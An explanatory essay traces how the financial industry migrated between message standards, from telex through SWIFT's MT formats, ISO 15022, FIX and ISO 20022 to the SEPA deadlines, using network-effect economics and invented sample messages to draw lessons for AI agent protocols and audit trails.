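# What financial messaging migrations teach about AI agent protocols and audit logs

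## What a message standard is, and why changing one is hard

A message standard is an agreement on the format and meaning of the messages that organisations' computers send each other. Banks use such standards to pay each other across borders, and investors, brokers and exchanges use others to place orders and settle trades. Since the 1970s the financial industry has replaced its main standards several times, and most replacements took a decade or more. Developers of AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to take actions through software, are now near the start of a similar process. They are writing standards for how agents send requests to tools and to one another, and rules for recording what the agents did.

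### The layers of a standard

"Message format" is a loose name for several separate agreements, and an industry can change one of them while leaving the rest alone.

The lowest layer is transport, the network that carries a message from sender to receiver. For international payments the usual carrier is SWIFT, a cooperative that banks founded in 1973, which moves messages but holds no money. The next layer is syntax, which is how a message is written down, and the one above that is semantics, which is what its fields mean. Two banks can share a syntax and still misunderstand each other. If one bank's "date" is the day the customer gave the order and the other's is the day the money moves, both computers will accept the field, but one of them will book the payment wrongly.

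General standards leave much optional because many kinds of firm use them. Each community therefore adds a usage guideline, a narrower rulebook for filling in the general standard. For example, ISO 20022, the newer international standard for financial messages, allows non-Latin scripts. Swift's *CBPR+ User Handbook* (2022), the manual to the rulebook for sending ISO 20022 payments across borders, restricted banks to Latin characters at first. It also requires every timestamp to state its offset from universal time. The handbook has three grades of rule. The network checks each message against the "formal" rules but not the "textual" ones, so a breach of a textual rule may go unnoticed until a receiving bank's software fails on the message. The third grade, "guidelines", covers recommended practice.

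The last layer consists of identifiers, the codes that name things outside the message, such as a BIC for a bank, an LEI for a legal entity, an account number, or a reference for the payment itself. Even a message with perfect syntax is little use if the sender and receiver have different codes for the same company.

### One payment in three formats

Take an invented payment. Marlow Tools Ltd, of 9 Cuba Street, Leeds, owes Brandt & Co of Kassel 12,500 euros for invoice 4471. Marlow's bank, Northfield, instructs Brandt's bank, Handelsbank Kassel. Over telex, the dial-up teleprinter network that banks used before SWIFT, the instruction might have run like this:

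```
FROM NORTHFIELD BANK LONDON TO HANDELSBANK KASSEL
TEST 40817
PLS PAY EUR 12,500 VALUE 14 MARCH TO BRANDT AND CO
A/C 0123456789 WITH YOU, BY ORDER OF MARLOW TOOLS LTD
9 CUBA STREET LEEDS, INVOICE 4471. SHARE CHARGES. REGARDS
```

A clerk could understand a free-text telex at once, but a bank's computer in the 1970s could do almost nothing with it because the sender chose the order and wording. *Origins and Development of SWIFT, 1973–2009* (Scott and Zachariadis, 2012) quotes a former Citigroup vice-president who remembered that somebody had to interpret each text and add the account numbers before typists copied it all onto forms. A single cross-border transaction often took more than ten telexes. A language model could fill in those forms today, but the sending and receiving banks would still have no agreed rule for deciding whether it had filled them in correctly.

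The same payment as an MT 103, the customer transfer in SWIFT's older MT family of formats, looks like this without its headers:

```
:20:NB250314-0071
:23B:CRED
:32A:250314EUR12500,
:50K:/40123456
MARLOW TOOLS LTD
9 CUBA STREET
LEEDS GB
:59:/0123456789
BRANDT AND CO
HAFENSTRASSE 56
34125 KASSEL DE
:70:INVOICE 4471
:71A:SHA
```

Each number between colons opens a field with a fixed meaning. Field 32A always holds the settlement date, the currency and the amount, in that order, so software can book the payment without a clerk. But much of the text inside the fields is still free-form. A sanctions filter, which searches payments for forbidden names and places, will find "Cuba" in field 50K but cannot distinguish a street from a country, so a person has to check. Brandt's accounting software has to guess that 4471 is an invoice number.

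The ISO 20022 equivalent is the pacs.008, which Swift's *Message Reference Guide* defines as the message that the payer's bank sends to the payee's bank, directly or through others, to move funds between their customers. Its usual syntax is XML, in which a named tag opens and closes every item. An abridged version:

```
<PmtId>
  <InstrId>NB250314-0071</InstrId>
  <EndToEndId>MARLOW-4471</EndToEndId>
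  <UETR>3f0c2a9e-5b7d-4c1e-9a42-7d1b6e8f0c35</UETR>
</PmtId>
<IntrBkSttlmAmt Ccy="EUR">12500</IntrBkSttlmAmt>
<IntrBkSttlmDt>2025-03-14</IntrBkSttlmDt>
<ChrgBr>SHAR</ChrgBr>
<Dbtr>
  <Nm>Marlow Tools Ltd</Nm>
  <PstlAdr>
    <StrtNm>Cuba Street</StrtNm>
    <BldgNb>9</BldgNb>
    <TwnNm>Leeds</TwnNm>
    <Ctry>GB</Ctry>
  </PstlAdr>
</Dbtr>
<RmtInf><Strd><RfrdDocInf>
  <Nb>4471</Nb>
</RfrdDocInf></Strd></RmtInf>
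```

Now the filter can read the country element, find GB and let the payment through.

| What software looks for | Telex | MT 103 | pacs.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, currency, date | somewhere in the text | field 32A | separate elements |
| Payer's country | somewhere in the text | in the address lines | its own element |
| Invoice number | somewhere in the text | free text in field 70 | its own element |
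| A third party for whom the payer is paying | only if the sender mentions it | no field | "ultimate debtor" |
| One reference for the whole payment | none | header field 121 | UETR element |

The richer format helps only if someone supplies richer data. J.P. Morgan's *Migration to ISO 20022* (2023), a guide for the bank's clients, converts a sample MT 103 into a pacs.008 field by field. The sender had entered the payer's address in coded lines, which MT allows as an alternative to 50K, so it converts into separate entries for street, building number, town and country. The payee's address, which the sender had typed as free text, becomes a single address line. The element for the customer's end-to-end reference contains "NOTPROVIDED".

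Converting a pacs.008 message to the older MT format loses data, which payments people call truncation. The name element of a pacs.008 allows the ampersand in "Brandt & Co", but MT does not, so under the handbook's rules the MT copy reads "Brandt . Co". That loss is trivial, but dropping the ultimate debtor would matter more, because a bank screening the payment would not see on whose behalf the payer was paying.

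### Agents, logs and audit trails

If Northfield has no account with Handelsbank, the payment passes through one or two other banks, and each writes its own message. The `InstrId` in the example is a point-to-point reference, which the next bank replaces with its own. The UETR serves as a trace identifier, an end-to-end reference that is created at the start of a transaction and that every party passes on unchanged.

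A log is one system's record of its own events. An audit trail is a set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what, when and on whose authority. If four banks keep good logs that have no common reference, they do not yet have an audit trail. When something goes wrong, an investigator must match entries by amount and date, but amount and date cannot distinguish two payments of 12,500 euros made on the same day.

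AI agents produce the same kind of chain. Suppose Marlow tells a purchasing agent to buy a spare part. The agent asks Brandt's sales agent for a price, and the sales agent queries a stock database and passes the delivery to a carrier's agent. Each step is a message, and some steps are delegations, in which one agent gives another a task and some authority. If the wrong part arrives, or the purchasing agent spends more than Marlow allowed, the records of what happened are split across three companies' logs.

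An agent protocol is a message standard for such exchanges. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) defines a protocol as rules for the format, sequence and meaning of messages, a definition that also covers the syntax and semantics of a payment standard. Two prominent examples are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent find another and hand it a task. The paper classifies nine protocols and concludes that no universally accepted standard had yet emerged. Many of the candidates overlap and do not work with one another. Finance is a useful comparison because it has faced the problems of getting independent firms onto one standard and making chains that cross company boundaries traceable for fifty years.

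### Why a better standard can wait

Economists usually start from *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985), which describes how some goods, above all the telephone, are worth more to each user the more other people use them. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of the field, splits this network effect into two parts. Each new adopter benefits the existing adopters and also strengthens everyone else's reason to adopt. The second part makes a standard hard to change, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. The installed base, the systems already running on the old standard, gives every firm a reason to expect no change.

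In a simple example, ten banks each deal with the other nine. Switching to a new format costs a bank 5, once, and yields 1 for each partner already using it, so a bank that switches after *k* partners have moved gets *k* − 5. The first to move loses 5, and a bank breaks even with five partners on the new format and gains only with six or more. If all ten move, each ends up 4 better off. It is stable for all the banks to stay or for all of them to move, because in either case no bank gains by changing its choice alone.

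Under strict conditions, ten sensible banks can reason their way out of an inferior standard. *Standardization, Compatibility and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that the benefits of standardisation cannot trap an industry in one if the firms have complete information and identical preferences. If the banks decide in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, the tenth will follow nine movers because that earns it 4. The ninth knows this, so it will follow eight movers, and the same reasoning extends back to the first bank, which moves because it can count on the rest to follow.

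The argument fails when information is incomplete. The industry can then stay on the old standard even when switching would serve it better, which the paper calls "excess inertia". Even with good information, Farrell and Klemperer doubt that anyone should rely on such a long chain of reasoning when there are many players. In the example, a bank considering whether to move first would break even only if it expected five of its nine partners to follow, which means giving each at least a 56 per cent chance of doing so.

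Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, added time. A transition has to be gradual, and the early adopters bear most of the cost of being incompatible while it lasts. One of their models has two users who each get a chance to switch only now and then, at random moments. Count the present arrangement as zero. Let *v*₁ be the yearly value of being alone on the new standard, *v*₂ the yearly value once both are there, λ the number of chances per year and *r* the interest rate. If the other user follows at its next chance, moving first is worth

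(*v*₁ + λ*v*₂/*r*) / (*r* + λ).

In an invented example, a bank loses 5 a year while it is alone on the new format and gains 4 a year once both banks have moved. Each bank gets a chance to switch every two years on average, and interest is 10 per cent. Moving first is then worth 25. Waiting for the other bank to go first is worth 26.4, even if staying on the old format after the other has left costs 1 a year until the waiting bank's own chance comes. Either bank would move first if it were sure the other never would, but each would rather follow. They can therefore both wait for years, although both would gain from the change.

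The 1986 paper compares firms in this position to penguins at the edge of the ice, which all want fish but don't want to dive first. When each firm stays only because it expects the others to stay, the paper compares them to horses tied together, which do not wander far. The paper also describes the opposite failure, where an industry switches when it should have stayed. This can happen because a firm that moves ignores the loss to the firms it strands on the old standard.

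### Ways to shift the balance

Three changes to the ten-bank example correspond to things that standards bodies and regulators actually do.

The first is translation, in which a third party converts messages between the formats. Suppose this gives a mover 0.4 for each partner that has not yet moved. Its payoff becomes *k* + 0.4(9 − *k*) − 5, and the threshold falls from six partners to three. A lone mover still loses 1.4, so translation doesn't give anyone a reason to move first.

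A charge for staying works at any level. A charge of 3 lowers the threshold to three partners, and a charge above 5 makes moving worthwhile for a bank whatever it expects the others to do.

| Gain from moving instead of staying, by partners already moved | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | −5 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| With translation | −1.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 4 |
| With a charge of 6 for staying | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

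A common date is the least expensive of the three, because it changes none of the payoffs. It works only if banks believe that the others will move. A bank that expects the other nine to move on that date does best to move too, for a gain of 4, but it does best to stay once its confidence in each partner drops below the same 56 per cent. An authority that has postponed one date will find it harder to convince banks that the next one will hold.

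Competing new standards can make switching worse than staying put. If five of the ten banks switch to one new format and five to another, each bank has four partners on its own format and ends up 1 worse off than if nobody had switched. Farrell and Klemperer call this splintering. One of their examples is fax, which was invented in 1843 but held back by competing, incompatible systems until the industry agreed on a common standard in the late 1970s.

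The example leaves out differences between banks in cost and size. A bank that is about to replace its payment system anyway may switch for almost nothing. Its move gives the bank with the next-lowest cost more reason to switch, and the chain continues until it reaches a bank whose cost exceeds the number of partners that have already switched. When a bank with a large share of everyone's traffic moves, it makes switching more worthwhile for all the others, which is why Farrell and Klemperer expect industries with a few large firms to escape such traps more easily.

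The example also assumes that a bank that moves keeps its old system running and can still reach every other bank. Suppose that banks on different formats cannot exchange messages at all, and that each lost partner reduces a bank's payoff by 1. The first mover now loses 14. The last holdout, cut off from nine partners, loses 9 by staying and would gain 4 by moving. This makes the migration much harder to start and much easier to finish. A translation service removes both penalties, so it helps the first banks move but also lets the last ones stay on the old format.

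## From telex to SWIFT and FIX, 1973 to 2003

The line "TEST 40817" in Northfield's telex is a test key, a number the receiving bank could use to check that a message was genuine. A clerk at the sending bank calculated it by hand from printed tables, using the currency and the amount, and a clerk at the receiving bank repeated the calculation. *The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT)*, Scott and Zachariadis's 2014 history of the cooperative, quotes Eric Sepkes, who worked at Citibank's London office in the 1960s. Sepkes recalled that some banks sent hundreds or thousands of these messages a day, and the procedure was prone to error. Each telex also had to be retyped.

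Telex was also slow, at about eight characters a second. Northfield's five lines would have taken about half a minute to send, and the public network was filling up. At Citibank in London, the typed forms then went to the floor above through a vacuum tube. One busy day the tube jammed, and the payments staff got no confirmations until they called in a chimney sweep.

### The MARTI ultimatum

By the late 1960s the largest banks were building private networks to escape these problems. A former Citigroup vice-president told Scott and Zachariadis that the 20 largest international banks did about 60 per cent of their business with each other, so a small group could capture most of the savings. That also gave each large bank a reason to want the others to adopt its format, because its correspondents (the foreign banks that acted as its agents) would then have to pay for the conversion.

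First National City Bank of New York, which became Citibank in 1976, pushed hardest. In 1973 a subsidiary developed MARTI (Machine Readable Telegraphic Input), and by mid-1974 the bank had tried it with one correspondent, Wilmington Trust. It then told its other correspondents to use MARTI by 31 March 1975. After that date it would return any instruction that arrived in another format, by telex or post.

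Many correspondents, particularly in Europe, refused to adopt another bank's format. Renato Polo, a banker at Banca Commerciale Italiana, told Scott and Zachariadis that accepting one meant becoming "captive to one correspondent", and that another bank could have come along the next month with a different format. A bank with fifty large partners might have ended up maintaining fifty formats.

### The cooperative answer

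The correspondents could refuse because they had an alternative. In the late 1960s six banks had started a "message-switching project", and by 1971 the group had grown to 68 banks in 11 countries, which paid for two feasibility studies. Logica, a London consultancy, studied the technical side, and the Stanford Research Institute studied the legal form. First National City Bank was one of the sponsors but kept developing MARTI at the same time.

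On 3 May 1973 the banks founded SWIFT as a cooperative under Belgian law, with 239 members in 15 countries. They chose Brussels partly because banks in New York and London would not have accepted each other's city. Members received shares according to their traffic, and each share obliged the holder to lend SWIFT up to $1,000 to build the network. The entrance fee was $3,200 for banks that had signed up by the end of September 1972 and $5,000 for later ones. The members elected the board. By 1982 SWIFT had repaid the cost of development.

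The banks disagreed despite their common ownership of SWIFT. A Barclays team reported in 1975 that each country had tried to impose its national standards on the rest, and that there was plenty of disagreement within countries too. The cooperative did change who had to adapt. Under MARTI, the receiving bank dictated the format and every sender had to follow it, whereas under SWIFT, as Polo put it, neither side could prevail over the other, so both had to alter their own systems.

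SWIFT's membership rose by 13 per cent, from 239 almost two years before the MARTI deadline to 270 at the end of 1975. That seems smaller than the "decisive landslide" towards SWIFT that Scott and Zachariadis, who report these figures, attribute to the ultimatum. The ultimatum may have mattered more for keeping existing members committed, since SWIFT had no working network to offer them until 1977. Prince Albert of Belgium sent the first message on 9 May 1977, and Citibank closed MARTI by the end of the year. By 19 February 1979 SWIFT was carrying more than 120,000 messages a day.

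### One message, two networks

When SWIFT began service, most of the world's banks still used telex. SWIFT's designers made the new format compatible with the old one, which spared early members years of paying to run two payment procedures side by side.

The sending bank prepared a single message, divided into SWIFT's numbered fields. Its communication software sent the message over the new network if the receiving bank was on SWIFT, and by telex if not. The designers had kept the layout close to telex practice, so a printed SWIFT message looked much like a telex with more structure, and a clerk at a bank outside the network could still read it. A joining bank could therefore still exchange messages with all its partners. Its savings grew as more of them joined, because their computers could process the fields directly.

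Telex and SWIFT overlapped for a long time. Jamie Shay, a banker who later ran SWIFT's standards department, remembered telexes still arriving, and staff sometimes misreading them, for "a great many years" after 1977. Telex use across all industries did not peak until 1987.

SWIFT's format also spread to uses its designers had not planned for. Sepkes recalled that after Citibank lost the contest over MARTI, it questioned why it needed a separate standard for internal messages. It put a thin wrapper around the SWIFT message and used that instead.

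Scott and Zachariadis found that the idea of a network effect "was not part of the consciousness" of the people who worked on SWIFT in the 1970s, although their choices look like a textbook answer to the switching problem. The founders wanted a closed society of banks that would enforce common formats among its members and so cut the cost of payments between them. They made the format compatible with telex because banks had to fit it into existing manual routines, and they did not expect the network to grow so large.

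SWIFT's success later brought the opposite complaint, that its installed base stifled innovation. The charge has some support. SWIFT owned both the network and the standards, and banks controlled SWIFT. International fund managers asked to join for years, and the members voted them down until 1992. In the 1990s large corporations with top credit ratings argued that this arrangement put the banks' priorities ahead of improvements that would have helped company treasurers. The telex layout also limited what later designers could do, but it is harder to blame the founders for that, because without the layout the early members would have had far fewer banks to send messages to.

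### Replacing ISO 7775 with ISO 15022

Securities firms had the most to complain about. When share trading surged in the early 1980s, a committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) designed a set of messages for it, ISO 7775, using SWIFT's syntax. SWIFT put about 50 of these messages into service in stages between 1984 and 1997. Custodian banks, which hold securities for investors, did most of the design, and the messages covered custodians' work but not the steps before a trade. Shay said SWIFT was accused of producing messages people couldn't use because it had talked to banks, although brokers and asset managers did the buying and selling.

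The standard also had technical faults. It allowed only 99 field numbers, the business meaning of some fields was unclear, and every amendment had to go through ISO, which usually took about 18 months.

The replacement, ISO 15022, came out in March 1999 and changed the way the standard worked. It contained a dictionary of business terms and rules for building messages, but no messages. SWIFT, as registration authority, could then add or amend messages without going back to ISO. The new fields also got around the shortage of numbers. For example, a trade date appears as

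```
98A::TRAD//19980420
```

where 98A means "a date" and TRAD states which date it is. Another four-letter code in the same field gives the settlement date. The standard permitted two syntaxes, one compatible with the older SWIFT messages, so that firms could keep some of their investment, and one based on EDIFACT, a United Nations syntax for trade documents.

Industry representatives had decided in 1997 to migrate. According to Finextra's *Bank of Bermuda deploys Mercator for ISO 15022 migration*, every firm had to be able to receive the new messages by November 2001 and to send them by November 2002. The earlier deadline for receiving meant that a firm could then start sending without asking whether its partners were ready. But few firms did, and in March 2002, four months after that deadline, only 12 per cent of live securities traffic was in the new format.

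| Date | Share of securities traffic in ISO 15022 |
|---|---|
| March 2002 | 12% |
| 5 June 2002 | 26% |
| August 2002 | 35% |
| 16 November 2002 (deadline) | 94% |
| mid-April 2003 | 99.5% |
| 31 May 2003 (old format ends) | 100% |

According to Finextra's *Swift prepares ISO 15022 contingency*, some institutions had been unwilling to spend the six-figure sums required for the change, and others had left it to the last minute. Many in the industry expected a postponement. Global Custodian's *SWIFT Decides Not to Postpone ISO 15022 Deadline* reported that SWIFT had refused, but would let members of a closed group keep exchanging the old messages until 31 May 2003. The chairman of SWIFT's securities committee called the group "an insurance policy".

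SWIFT automatically enrolled every securities user in its contingency plan but charged only those that were not ready, according to Finextra's *Swift confirms contingency plans for November ISO deadline*. They would pay a monthly fee that rose over time and a surcharge on each old message. Finextra's *Swift monitors compliance as 7775 window closes* reports that in the last month, a firm still sending ISO 7775 faced a charge of from €10,000 to more than €45,000, depending on its price tier. SWIFT also gave small users free templates and training, built a tool for testing messages without a partner, and called customers that had shown no activity.

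Shortly before the deadline, WatersTechnology's *800 Firms Likely to Miss Swift 15022 Deadline* reported that about 800 of 3,200 firms had not migrated. Yet Global Custodian reported that 94 per cent of traffic had moved by the deadline. The late firms must have been mostly small senders, which is why SWIFT could give them six more months.

In the three months before the deadline, the new format's share of traffic rose from about a third to nearly all, though no firm had yet paid a charge. The fixed date, the announced penalties and the telephone campaign were all in effect at once, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed. Scott and Zachariadis attribute the shift mainly to deadlines and penalties. They add that securities firms saw the new standard's value only after moving to it, and that the expense left them reluctant to migrate again. The Global Treasurer's *SWIFT Completes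 15022 Migration* (2003) reported the end of the old format on the network, and SWIFT expected its average message price for 2003 to be 10 to 15 per cent lower than the year before.

Firms were still using ISO 7775 inside their own systems, and with some clients, more than a decade later. Swift still lists it among the standards in use in the securities industry.

SWIFT used the same method on its busiest payment message. The MT 103, which had stricter rules for each field, ran alongside the old MT 100 for three years. From 16 November 2003, the network accepted only the MT 103, according to The Global Treasurer's *SWIFT MT 103 Migration Successfully Completed* (2003). SWIFT could end an old format this way because every message passed through its computers, where it could reject formats it no longer allowed.

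### FIX starts with two firms

FIX, the standard that fund managers and brokers adopted for trading, had no network owner and no deadline. In the early 1990s a few brokers and exchanges offered electronic trading, each in its own way. Jim Kaye, who runs the FIX Trading Community, the non-profit that maintains the protocol, recalls in *The story of the FIX trading protocol* that trading electronically with five brokers took five systems, sometimes with five screens. An asset manager might have up to a hundred brokers to choose from. In WatersTechnology's *WorldStreet's Lamoureux*, Bob Lamoureux recalls counting 184 communications lines into the trading floor at the fund manager Fidelity.

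In 1992 Fidelity and one of its brokers, Salomon Brothers, began to design a common format for the messages between them. *Brief History of the FIX Protocol*, by the software vendor Rapid Addition, says they first used it in 1993 under the name SBX. They then invited Goldman Sachs, Putnam and Robert Fleming to join, and changed the name to Financial Information eXchange. The first public version, FIX 2.7, covered only shares and had 17 message types and 103 fields. The FIX Trading Community has given two dates for that version, 1994 in its anniversary statement in Markets Media's *FIX Trading Community Celebrates 30 Years* (2024) and 1995 in its own introduction.

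A standard that starts as a link between two firms avoids most of the switching problem. Fidelity and Salomon benefited from the first day, whether or not anyone else joined. When a second broker adopted the format, Fidelity could reuse most of its existing software.

Brokers and exchanges with working protocols still had good reasons to resist FIX. Brennan Carley was then at Instinet, an electronic broker with its own protocol. He recalls in Markets Media's *FIX Phenomenon* that such firms would have preferred to keep what they had, because a customer that had written software for one broker's protocol was less likely to leave. But customers paid the commissions, and large fund managers such as Fidelity and Twentieth Century told their brokers that they wanted FIX. A broker that refused risked losing their orders. Carley adds that FIX was replacing a "babble of protocols", not one entrenched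 standard, and that users felt little loyalty to any of them. Exchanges and clearing houses, many of them member-owned utilities at the time, were the last to adopt FIX.

FIX may have succeeded where MARTI had failed because of who was pressing whom to adopt it. Citibank tried to impose a private format on banks that both sent and received payments and could turn to a cooperative instead. Fidelity and the other fund managers asked firms competing for their business to use an open format, and no single company would profit from its adoption.

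A TowerGroup survey later found that nearly all the North American brokers and banks that responded used FIX, as did nearly 80 per cent of the investors, according to WatersTechnology's *Survey*. The organisation behind FIX had commissioned the study, and the firms that responded were probably more enthusiastic about FIX than average, but few people in the market would have disputed that it was widely used.

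### How a FIX message and session work

A FIX message in its original syntax is a string of numbered tags, each followed by an equals sign and a value. In the invented order below, a vertical bar replaces the unprintable character that separates the fields.

```
8=FIX.4.2|9=113|35=D|49=FUND|56=BROKER|34=12|
52=20020315-14:30:05|11=A71|21=1|55=XYZ|54=1|38=500|
40=2|44=25|60=20020315-14:30:05|10=039|
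```

Tag 35 gives the message type, and D means a new order. FUND (49) is sending it to BROKER (56). FUND wants to buy (54=1) 500 shares (38) of XYZ (55) at a limit price (40=2) of 25 (44), and its own reference for the order is A71 (11). Tags 9 and 10 help the receiver detect damage in transit. Tag 9 gives the length of the message body in characters. Tag 10 is a checksum, the remainder when the sum of the numeric codes of all the characters before tag 10 is divided by 256. Here it is 39. If the receiver calculates a different checksum, the message is corrupt.

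FIX's syntax is terse, which suited fund managers and brokers because they cared about speed. A trade date that takes 19 characters in ISO 15022 takes 11 in FIX (`75=19980420`). The syntax is also simple enough for a programmer to read on a screen.

Two firms exchange these messages within a session. One side, the initiator, opens the connection and sends a logon message (35=A) that proposes a heartbeat interval. The other side, the acceptor, checks the initiator's identity and replies with its own logon. Each side numbers its messages in tag 34. The specification, as reproduced in OnixS's *Session Protocol*, describes the protocol as "optimistic", meaning that the receiver does not confirm each message and errors show up as gaps in the numbering. When neither side has anything to send, both send heartbeats (35=0) so that they soon detect a dead connection or a lost message.

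Suppose FUND sends messages 12 to 16 and number 13 never arrives. BROKER's software detects that 14 followed 12 and sends a resend request (35=2). The exchange operator Cboe's specification for its members allows two ways to recover. The receiver can discard 14 to 16 and request everything from 13 onwards, or keep them and request only 13. Either way, it must not process 14 before 13, since 13 might be an order and 14 its cancellation.

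Cboe's *Logon Message Fields* warns that a member logging back on after a broken connection may find the exchange's message numbers further ahead than expected. The missing messages are probably reports of completed trades, so the member should request them. The exchange also requests any messages it missed, but the member may not want to repeat an order whose price is out of date. The member can instead send a "gap fill", which skips the missing numbers without placing the orders again.

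These rules give each pair of firms a complete, ordered record of the messages between them. The numbering covers only that link. When BROKER passes the order on to an exchange, it uses a different session with different numbers.

### Why version 4.2 stayed in use

The early FIX specification had only about 20 pages on how to use the protocol, and firms filled the gaps in their own ways. New versions followed quickly, including FIX 4.2 in 2000 and FIX 4.4, with much better support for bonds, in 2003, but many firms never upgraded.

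SWIFT's members made decisions together and the network enforced them, but in FIX each pair of firms decides for itself. To upgrade, both firms have to do the programming and testing at the same time, though the upgrade does not improve a broker's hundreds of other links. If a fund needs one more piece of information in an order, the two firms can agree on an extra field instead. FIX set aside tag numbers 5000 to 9999 for such private use, and firms have since taken all of them.

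TowerGroup's 2005 global survey provides the best-dated figures on which versions of FIX firms used. Euromoney's *Trading protocols* reported that in foreign exchange, a market new to FIX, 15 per cent of the brokers and banks surveyed and 25 per cent of the investors already used version 4.4. TowerGroup expected these shares to reach 40 and 60 per cent by 2008. According to WatersTechnology's *User Survey*, brokers would have to keep several versions running at once.

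Practitioners in share trading, where firms had older links, reported something different. In about 2007 a poster on the FIX forum asked which versions people used. In *FIX user demographics*, a practitioner who had worked at UBS and the trading firm Susquehanna estimated that about half of equity connections used 4.0 and half used 4.2. This person had not seen a single link upgraded in six years. Another reply named a broker's system that could use only 4.0 and an investors' order system that used only 4.2. These are the recollections of a few people, but they fit the incentives.

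The maintainers eventually gave up trying to move every firm to the newest version. Since 2010 a firm can use the newest fields with any supported version and still comply with the standard, which removed most of the remaining reason to upgrade. FIX Trading Community's *FIX Family of Standards* lists four supported versions, and describes 4.4 as one of the most widely adopted and 4.2 as widely used for shares, foreign exchange and listed derivatives. *TT FIX schema*, documentation from the trading-software firm Trading Technologies, still specifies version 4.2, with a list of corrections from May 2001.

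## ISO 20022 and the euro payments deadline, 2000 to 2016

Around 2000, a share trade usually involved two families of messages. The fund manager sent its order to a broker in FIX, then told its custodian to take delivery of the shares in one of SWIFT's formats. Both messages contained a security, a quantity and a trade date, but FIX and SWIFT wrote them differently. A firm that handled both stages needed software for each and a converter between them. ISO 15022 had a dictionary of fields, but a field such as `98A::TRAD` ties the meaning "trade date" to SWIFT's way of writing it.

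### Designing the meaning before the message

ISO published ISO 20022, the successor to ISO 15022, in 2004. Its designers had first called it the second edition of ISO 15022. The standard is mainly a procedure for designing messages, and it separates a message's meaning from its syntax.

Analysts start by describing the business process, which for a customer payment means who takes part and what each party needs to know. A debtor owes money to a creditor, and each has an account with a bank, which the standard calls an agent. The analysts record this in UML, a notation software designers use to diagram things and the relations between them.

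Each thing in the diagrams then gets an entry in a shared dictionary. The entry for "postal address", for instance, gives a definition and lists parts such as street name, building number, town and country. To create a message, a designer picks entries from the dictionary and decides which are required and how often each may occur. The resulting message definition does not yet have a syntax.

Fixed rules then turn the definition into a syntax, which at first was only XML. Software applies the rules to generate a schema, a file that a bank's computer uses to check incoming messages. The rules also shorten the names, so the debtor and the postal address in Northfield's pacs.008 appear as `Dbtr` and `PstlAdr`. ISO later added rules for ASN.1, a notation that allows much more compact messages than XML, without having to redefine terms such as debtor.

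Another fixed format would have added one more to convert. If an industry uses six formats, converting directly between every pair in both directions takes 30 converters. Converting each format to and from the shared dictionary's terms takes 12, and a seventh format adds 2 instead of 12. ISO 20022 includes a method for working back from an existing format to the dictionary, called reverse engineering. The dictionary also lets a payment message and a fund order use the same definition of an address, so programmers do not have to learn it twice.

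Communities still needed usage guidelines, because two of them could choose different optional elements and reject each other's valid messages.

### FIX and SWIFT try to converge

In July 2001 the organisations behind FIX and SWIFT agreed that both would adopt "ISO 15022 XML", an early name for what became ISO 20022. They hoped it would join trading to settlement. WatersTechnology's *FIX Will Go On, With Changes, Despite Swift Convergence* described FIX as dominant in the front office, where firms trade, and SWIFT as owner of the back office, where they settle. The agreement promised the first link between the two, according to *Fix and Swift seek single industry standard*.

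Firms did not pay to move to ISO 20022. *Wandering Off Course?*, an A-Team Insight article from about 2010, attributes this to their reluctance to spend money on a new standard without a return on the investment or a regulator's order. Firms that had already invested in ISO 15022 saw very little benefit in replacing it with ISO 20022 for the same messages.

The reluctance made sense because a fund manager's orders reached its brokers whether or not its settlement department used the same dictionary. A common standard would mainly have saved money for firms that handled both stages. Those firms would have paid for the change immediately but saved money only after their partners had moved too, and most of them already had a working converter.

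In 2008 SWIFT, the maintainers of FIX, and the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, which maintains the derivatives standard FpML, proposed coexistence instead. Their "investment roadmap" would have let each standard keep its own syntax. A common data dictionary would have defined the shared terms, and software would have converted messages automatically wherever a transaction passed from one standard to another. Supporters argued that no firm would have to scrap a working system. Arun Aggarwal, a SWIFT regional director, told A-Team Insight that firms adopt standards at different paces, so SWIFT had turned to coexistence "rather than forced migration".

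The objection to coexistence is that it preserves much of the cost it is supposed to remove. A firm still has to run several systems and follow each transaction through all of them, and the duplicated work creates errors as well as expense. Someone also has to update the conversions whenever a standard changes. Two years after the announcement, the common dictionary had made very little progress, and Aggarwal conceded that the roadmap had stalled. Coexistence spared firms the cost of migrating but gave none of them a reason to pay for the common dictionary.

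### Euro payments without a deadline

Euro payments are a better test of what a rule adds, because banks could use the ISO 20022 formats for several years before a law required them to. Euro notes and coins replaced national cash in 2002, but an electronic payment within Germany or France still used that country's own formats and account numbers. The Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA) was meant to replace these national arrangements with common ones. The European Payments Council, which banks set up, designed a SEPA credit transfer for sending money and a SEPA direct debit that lets a company, such as an electricity supplier, collect money from a customer's account.

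Credit transfers started on 28 January 2008 and direct debits on 2 November 2009. The national versions stayed available, and the banks aimed to have the new ones in general use by December 2010.

Banks joined quickly. By October 2010 more than 4,400 had signed up for the credit transfer and more than 3,000 for the direct debit, according to The Global Treasurer's *ECB Sets Regulatory End-dates for SEPA* (2010). But signing up only meant that a bank could handle the new payments, and few customers were sending them. In July 2009 just under 2 per cent of euro-area credit transfers used the new format, according to *SEPA* (2009). Kreditwesen's *Perspektiven im Zahlungsverkehr* quotes a European Central Bank (ECB) indicator that rose from 6.2 per cent in January 2010 to 9.3 per cent in August. The share for direct debits in August was well below 1 per cent.

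In an October 2010 speech, *The Single Euro Payments Area*, the ECB board member Gertrude Tumpel-Gugerell listed the causes: the economy was weak, the first firms to move in a network industry risked being at a disadvantage, and banks would not fully abandon their old systems until they had a definite end date. Two years earlier, banks had unanimously asked for a legal end date, as one would expect of firms waiting for each other to move, the behavior Farrell and Saloner described.

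The European Commission argued for a law in a proposal reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2010)775* (2010). Based on the trend from the launch to August 2010, it estimated that credit transfers would take around 30 years to migrate. Even on a more optimistic view, it thought migration was very unlikely to take less than 15 to 20 years.

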